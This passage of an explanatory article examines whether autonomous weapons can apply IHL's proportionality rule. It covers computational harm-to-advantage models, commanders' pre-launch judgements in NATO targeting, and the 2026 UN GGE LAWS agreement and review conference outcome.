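Zając avoids the conversion by dividing the assessment into three tasks: estimating the harm, assessing the advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive. Software already helps with the first, which is largely a matter of physics. People would do the other two in advance, or make them unnecessary by using the weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this last option covers most fighting at sea and almost all fighting in the air.

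For a strike on a particular target, a commander would set the maximum acceptable civilian harm before launch. The weapon would estimate the harm on arrival and attack only if the estimate was below the limit. The limit becomes outdated when the target's military importance changes. A railway line will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, but a building may stop being the centre of the enemy's defence within an hour.

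If the weapon is to search for targets itself, commanders would attach a "price tag" to each type of target, deciding every few days, for example, how much civilian harm would be justified to destroy a tank in a given sector. The weapon could not recognise that a particular tank was blocking a vital road, so it would give that tank only the general value set for tanks. Zając expects this to make the weapon more cautious than a human soldier.

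But the weapon might attack a tank that its crew had abandoned. Zając thinks commanders must allow for such errors, and notes that soldiers make them too. On van den Boogaard's scale, the advantage of destroying a wreck is at most marginal, so any civilian death would be excessive. A weapon that cannot tell wrecks from working tanks would therefore need a very low limit on the civilian harm it may cause wherever there were many wrecks.

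Critics reject any attempt to state a target's worth in civilian lives. The IHL scholar Louise Doswald-Beck wrote that "it is impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Zając replies that rough limits are possible, since almost everyone would agree that a hundred civilian deaths are too many for destroying a tank and that one usually is not. An army still has to set its limit somewhere in the wide range between those numbers. A limit near the bottom makes the proposal quite defensible, but it also rules out many attacks that a commander could lawfully order.

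### A model from Amsterdam

Researchers in Amsterdam and The Hague have tried to express the comparison as a program. Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*, presented a model for software that advises commanders. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, extended the approach to a whole targeting system. Their design is hypothetical, and they do not claim that anyone could build all of it today.

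The system starts with intelligence about the situation and the commander's goals, which are minimum levels of military advantage. It uses these to list possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon and method. It then predicts each attack's possible results and their probabilities.

Next, people label many possible results with numbers for military advantage and for values such as civilian life. A program learns from these labels to score unlabelled results. The system then combines the scores with the probabilities to get the expected advantage (MA) and expected incidental harm (IH) of each attack.

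An attack passes the proportionality test if

IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. Other tests remove weapons that treaties prohibit and attacks that fall short of the commander's goals. To minimise harm, the system also looks for the attack with the lowest ratio. Its output is a list of the attacks that pass every test, ranked by military advantage.

Suppose, with invented figures, that destroying a radar station is worth 10 points and that p is 0.5. A large bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying it, artillery 80 percent and a guided missile 70 percent.

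| Attack | Expected advantage | Expected harm | Harm divided by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Artillery at night | 8 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Guided missile at night | 7 | 1.4 | 0.20 |

The bomb fails the proportionality test. Artillery passes it but fails the test for minimising harm, because the missile has a lower ratio, so only the missile remains. As Kwik and colleagues write the minimisation formula, no more than one attack can pass it, so their ranked list would never have more than one entry.

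The attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage may also not have the lowest expected harm. An attack with an expected advantage of 9 and an expected harm of 1.6 would have a ratio of 0.18 and be chosen over the missile, although it endangers civilians slightly more. Kwik and colleagues can defend this up to a point, since the law does not require a commander to give up too much military advantage to reduce harm.

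The model handles van den Boogaard's strike on the enemy commander without a third factor. If success is worth 10 points but has a 10 percent chance, the expected advantage is 1. Expected harm of 5 then gives a ratio of 5, far above the threshold. This calculation expresses the Chatham House method in numbers. The top left cell of his matrix is harder to reproduce, because a fixed ratio treats marginal harm for marginal advantage the same as massive harm for massive advantage. The attacking commander's minimum goals might exclude attacks that offer only marginal advantage, but the commander could set those goals very low.

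Choosing p is the legal judgement, and the formula supplies neither p nor the human labels. The answers to van den Boogaard's survey could give programmers some evidence for both, but programmers would still have to decide whose answers to use and how to handle disagreement.

In a later version, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) let the commander delegate only some of the tests, for example by using the proportionality module as an adviser. The commander remains responsible for the attack. They cite van den Boogaard and Roorda's 2021 chapter to support the view that what to delegate should be a matter of military judgement. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) continues this work and examines how to combine the uncertainty of an attack with the scoring of its results.

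Taylor Woodcock, one of the modellers on the first paper, later wrote an article on decision-support systems. It concluded that they could not make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires, according to the Asser Institute (2023), the research institute in The Hague that published the paper. Maathuis (2026) finds that computational models for military decision support rarely address automated proportionality assessment.

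### Software that advises commanders

Van den Boogaard wanted the results of his survey to assist commanders, and researchers now study how armies use software meant to assist them. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska interviewed American and Dutch military practitioners about systems that analyse data, identify targets and recommend actions. Klonowska found that introducing these systems is slow and difficult, and that they often add uncertainty. The thesis's bibliography includes van den Boogaard's thesis, and its acknowledgements list him among the colleagues whose comments on drafts helped shape the work.

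The "tinkering" of the title is the constant modification and retraining of the software, sometimes by engineers at the front. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska explained that armies usually cannot test the updated systems adequately and that a small change in the code can have big consequences. Software that advises on proportionality might therefore pass its tests and then give different advice after an update.

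Klonowska also examined attempts to encode the standard of reasonableness and concluded that they do not produce objective or reasonable decisions. Developers make subjective choices when they select data and design a model, and those choices influence what commanders come to accept as reasonable. In the Amsterdam model, whoever labels the results and sets p would have this influence. Klonowska's argument supports van den Boogaard's doubt that software could make the rule objective, but counts against his hope that such software would refine it.

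Many systems give their output a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be correct. Armies have experimented with setting a minimum score in advance, partly so that users reject the system less often. Klonowska warns that a score does not translate directly into legal doubt. A score of 90 percent would not by itself make a commander "very confident" in van den Boogaard's sense, because he would also need to know how the system performs where he is using it. Klonowska therefore expects commanders to question whether relying on the software is reasonable in each situation.

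Klonowska does see a possible benefit for civilians in software that analyses the indirect consequences of an attack, because it could expand what a reasonable commander has to consider. If the software shows that bombing a substation will cut off a hospital's water, the commander can hardly claim afterwards that the harm was unforeseeable.

Dorsey (2025) traces the habit of quantifying such decisions to the Vietnam War, and argues that commanders must fulfil the duty of constant care and take all the required precautions in attack before and during the proportionality assessment. A program that scores only the attacks it is given could approve a strike as proportionate even though a safer one was possible.

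## Human control and the treaty talks: the 2021 chapter and the 2024 essay

In a 2021 book chapter, van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda argued that people make the important decisions even when an army uses autonomous weapons. They thought the debate had been misguided from the outset because it focused too narrowly on the weapon and how much of its operation a human controls. In their view, the law requires control over the effects of force, which people can exercise through decisions before, during and even after a weapon's use. Restricting certain weapons is only one way to exercise that control.

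If they are right, the 2015 conclusion is a weaker argument for a ban than it may seem, because officers can make the proportionality assessment instead. Roorda had gone further in 2015, the same year Van den Boogaard published an article on whether robots will ever manage such assessments, and called that debate "both speculative and irrelevant".

### From NATO headquarters to the launch

Roorda's 2015 paper describes the human decisions in detail, using NATO's doctrine for choosing targets. NATO's highest political body, the North Atlantic Council, first approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or electric power. The campaign commander sets goals within those limits, and the staff then work through six phases. In practice, they carry out some at the same time and return to earlier ones when circumstances change.

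Roorda's example is a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks. The table applies the six phases to a drone like the Harpy that searches for air-defence radars. The details are invented.

| Phase | What people decide | Where proportionality comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis of goals | Aircraft need a safe corridor, so the staff want to destroy the radars along it | Not yet, though the staff may plan to destroy only military targets |
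| 2. Target development | Analysts establish which type of radar the enemy uses and roughly where | Analysts notice that some radars may be near villages |
| 3. Capability analysis | The staff compare the drone with a guided missile and with jamming | They reject any means likely to cause excessive harm |
| 4. Assignment | The commander gives the task to a drone unit and limits the search area and flight time | The limits keep the drone away from the villages |
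| 5. Planning and execution | The unit studies civilians' daily movements and the warhead's effects, then launches | The person who launches makes the final judgement |
| 6. Assessment | The staff find out what the drone hit | They reconsider the danger to civilians before attacking again |

Proportionality comes up several times, but Roorda considers the decision at the "point of no return" central. Every attack has such a point, after which people can no longer influence the direct effects. A sniper reaches it on pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For the drone, it comes at launch, although the drone may not find a radar until much later.

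The person who launches the weapon therefore has to consider the present situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, how the situation may change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. The weapon only has to be suitable for the situation at hand.

That judgement is harder when the staff have not located the target. Roorda distinguishes targets that the staff have identified and checked individually from those that belong to an approved set. If the staff know where a radar is, they can study the houses around it, but if they know only its type, they have to consider every place in the search area where the drone might find one. Their assessment then resembles the one that van den Boogaard's thesis requires for a whole operation, even if the drone makes only one strike.

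### When civilians arrive after the launch

Suppose the drone takes off at dawn, when the search area is empty, and at ten o'clock a group of refugees stops to rest beside a radar truck. The judgement at dawn may have been correct, but a strike at ten could cause excessive harm, and nobody can call the drone back.

The danger grows with the length of the flight. If there is a 2 percent chance in any ten minutes that civilians will arrive at the radar and stay there, the chance that they are there after six hours is about 52 percent.

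Roorda argues that the commander must anticipate such changes before launch. The commander can shorten the mission, reduce the search area, gather more intelligence, warn civilians or have troops seal off the area. The commander can also attack only types of target that do not resemble anything civilian. If doubts remain, the commander must postpone or cancel the attack. The UN's group of governmental experts on these weapons, the GGE LAWS, also recommended limiting the types of target and the duration and scope of operations in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

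Even with these precautions, the duty to cancel an attack that becomes excessive remains a problem. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after firing. When a drone searches for hours, civilians have time to arrive, and if nobody is watching, their arrival may not become apparent to anyone. A commander should not be able to escape the duty by leaving the drone unwatched. If a drone with a video link and a recall command is available and could carry out the attack, the duty to choose weapons that spare civilians is a strong reason to use it instead.

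Van den Boogaard and Roorda also count decisions made after a weapon's use as a form of control. Such decisions can make the next attack safer, but they come too late to protect the refugees.

Roorda also notes that a more sophisticated weapon may be able to operate lawfully in more complex surroundings, but its commander may understand it less well and so restrict it more. Technical progress therefore does not by itself give the commander more freedom to use the weapon.

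Jonathan Kwik cited the 2021 chapter in a model of a targeting system he developed with Zurek and van Engers. In 2024 he completed a doctoral thesis on how commanders can use autonomous weapons lawfully. Like Roorda, Kwik approaches the problem from the perspective of the person who uses the weapon. Diplomats negotiating a treaty also have to decide whether to ban some weapons no matter how carefully a commander would use them.

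### The 2024 essay

Van den Boogaard's March 2024 essay addresses the problem facing diplomats in the GGE LAWS. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, and decides by consensus. He had been a member of the Dutch delegation for four years, but he wrote the essay in his personal capacity.

After ten years of talks, states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons or on which ones to prohibit. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, complained in 2022 that certain states were using the consensus rule as a veto. In *Warning! Obstacles Ahead! The Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), van den Boogaard was more hopeful. He found the discussions lively and at times very constructive, and he valued the participation of the five permanent members of the Security Council. But he acknowledged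 that some states were in no hurry, while others wanted a blanket ban that their opponents might never accept.

Much of the discussion since 2013 had been about "meaningful human control", meaning the human involvement that the use of force should require. Van den Boogaard thinks states used the phrase "primarily as a lightning conductor". They could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so they tried to agree on how much human control its lawful use requires, and failed at that too. He recalls states that thought they disagreed but might have found common ground if they had been talking about the same systems. Roorda objected instead that the elements other writers proposed for meaningful human control were necessary for the lawful use of any weapon, so the phrase seemed to add nothing to existing law.

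The essay also discusses the two-tier approach, which France and Germany introduced in 2021. Under it, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Van den Boogaard warns that the prohibition might end up as a single sentence banning weapons that "cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law", which the law already forbids. Such a ban would also cover few weapons, since even a crude one can usually be used lawfully somewhere, such as an empty desert. He therefore considers regulating the other weapons the real challenge.

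For these he proposes the principle that people must not delegate certain decisions to algorithms in certain contexts. His main example is applying the proportionality rule and taking precautions in a complex, changing environment where civilians are present. He also mentions self-learning systems whose actions nobody can predict, a concern he raised in his 2016 post.

By contrast, he considers an anti-missile system in an unpopulated area unproblematic in most cases, partly because people have exercised their judgement long before the launch. This reasoning, which is also that of the 2021 chapter, works here because the operators can decide in advance what the system may shoot at, and little is likely to happen around the target that would change their decision, whereas in a village the decision may be out of date within minutes.

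Van den Boogaard does not say whether someone must therefore approve each strike in the village or a very short mission would be enough. Roorda's reasoning would allow the short mission if the commander could be confident that nothing important would change. A treaty would have to settle this, because the two answers permit different weapons.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite the essay in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the emergence of the two-tier approach, but do not rely on its argument about proportionality. They adapt a method the UN's climate panel uses to assess risk, which combines the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures reduce the danger. They hope this would help separate weapons that are predictable enough from those that are not, although predictability is a matter of degree.

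Their method fits van den Boogaard's examples quite well. An anti-missile system poses less risk in an empty area because it endangers fewer civilians. But sorting weapons into two tiers is difficult because the same system could be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. States may therefore have to restrict where and how armies use it instead of banning it as a type.

### The agreement of September 2026

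When van den Boogaard wrote the essay, the GGE had just begun work on a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the talks and proposed a draft that states revised over three years.

Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still saw important differences over the definition and human control, and thought the group might not reach consensus. But the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

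The report describes, for the first time, what the group means by a lethal autonomous weapon. A draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called it an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Before states adopted the final wording, In den Bosch explained that it concerns what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. A particular group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as an enemy formation, counts as a specific group. If the attackers choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system falls within the description. On this reading, a Harpy-type drone is covered because its operators choose radars as a class but not the radar it will hit.

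States also agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment". Turkey's delegate accepted these words on the understanding that they set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Italy's delegate said at a preparatory meeting the following week that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both statements are compatible with van den Boogaard and Roorda's view that people can exercise control through earlier decisions.

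The agreement only partly supports the lightning conductor argument. States agreed on the definition and on human control at the same time, as one would expect if the lack of a definition had been holding them back. But they still disagreed about how much control to require, and a shared definition does not remove such policy differences. Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, Cuba wanted meaningful control throughout a weapon's life cycle, and Russia wanted each state to decide on the form of control.

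Van den Boogaard's warning about repeating existing law was more accurate. In August, the ICRC had praised the draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for capturing much of the group's discussion. But after the final negotiations, its delegate said that the report mainly recalled general principles and rules of IHL and lacked the operational guidance that developers and users need. States had dropped proposed bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

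States disagreed on whether the report follows the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba regretted that the approach was absent and Brazil said that states had weakened the prohibitions.

Some of the omissions matter particularly for judgements made before launch. Norway said the report lacked a requirement for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. If a drone is allowed to extend its own search from radars to trucks, the commander's assessment no longer covers what it does. Norway and several other states also regretted the loss of provisions on reliability and predictability. In den Bosch pointed out that the risk measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, so the report retains part of what a commander needs.

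### The review conference and the Dutch position

The Convention's review conference was to make the next decision in November. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* reports that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. By September more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch thought the group's report understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

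Other states wanted to go more slowly. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. The United States wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies. Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported on 21 November that the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. States agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The Campaign's complaint about the consensus rule therefore still has merit,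 although the September report was also produced under that rule.

The Netherlands supports a legally binding instrument, according to van den Boogaard's essay, but it does not want to give up autonomous weapons altogether. The Dutch representative, In den Bosch, addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. In the speech, published as *UNGA 1C80* (Kingdom of the Netherlands, 2025), he recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and insisted that armies use them within IHL. He called for clear measures, not tied to a particular technology, where existing law is insufficient. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, welcomed the September agreement as an important step that the Netherlands had helped shape. In November, states did not commit to turning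 that agreement into a binding instrument.
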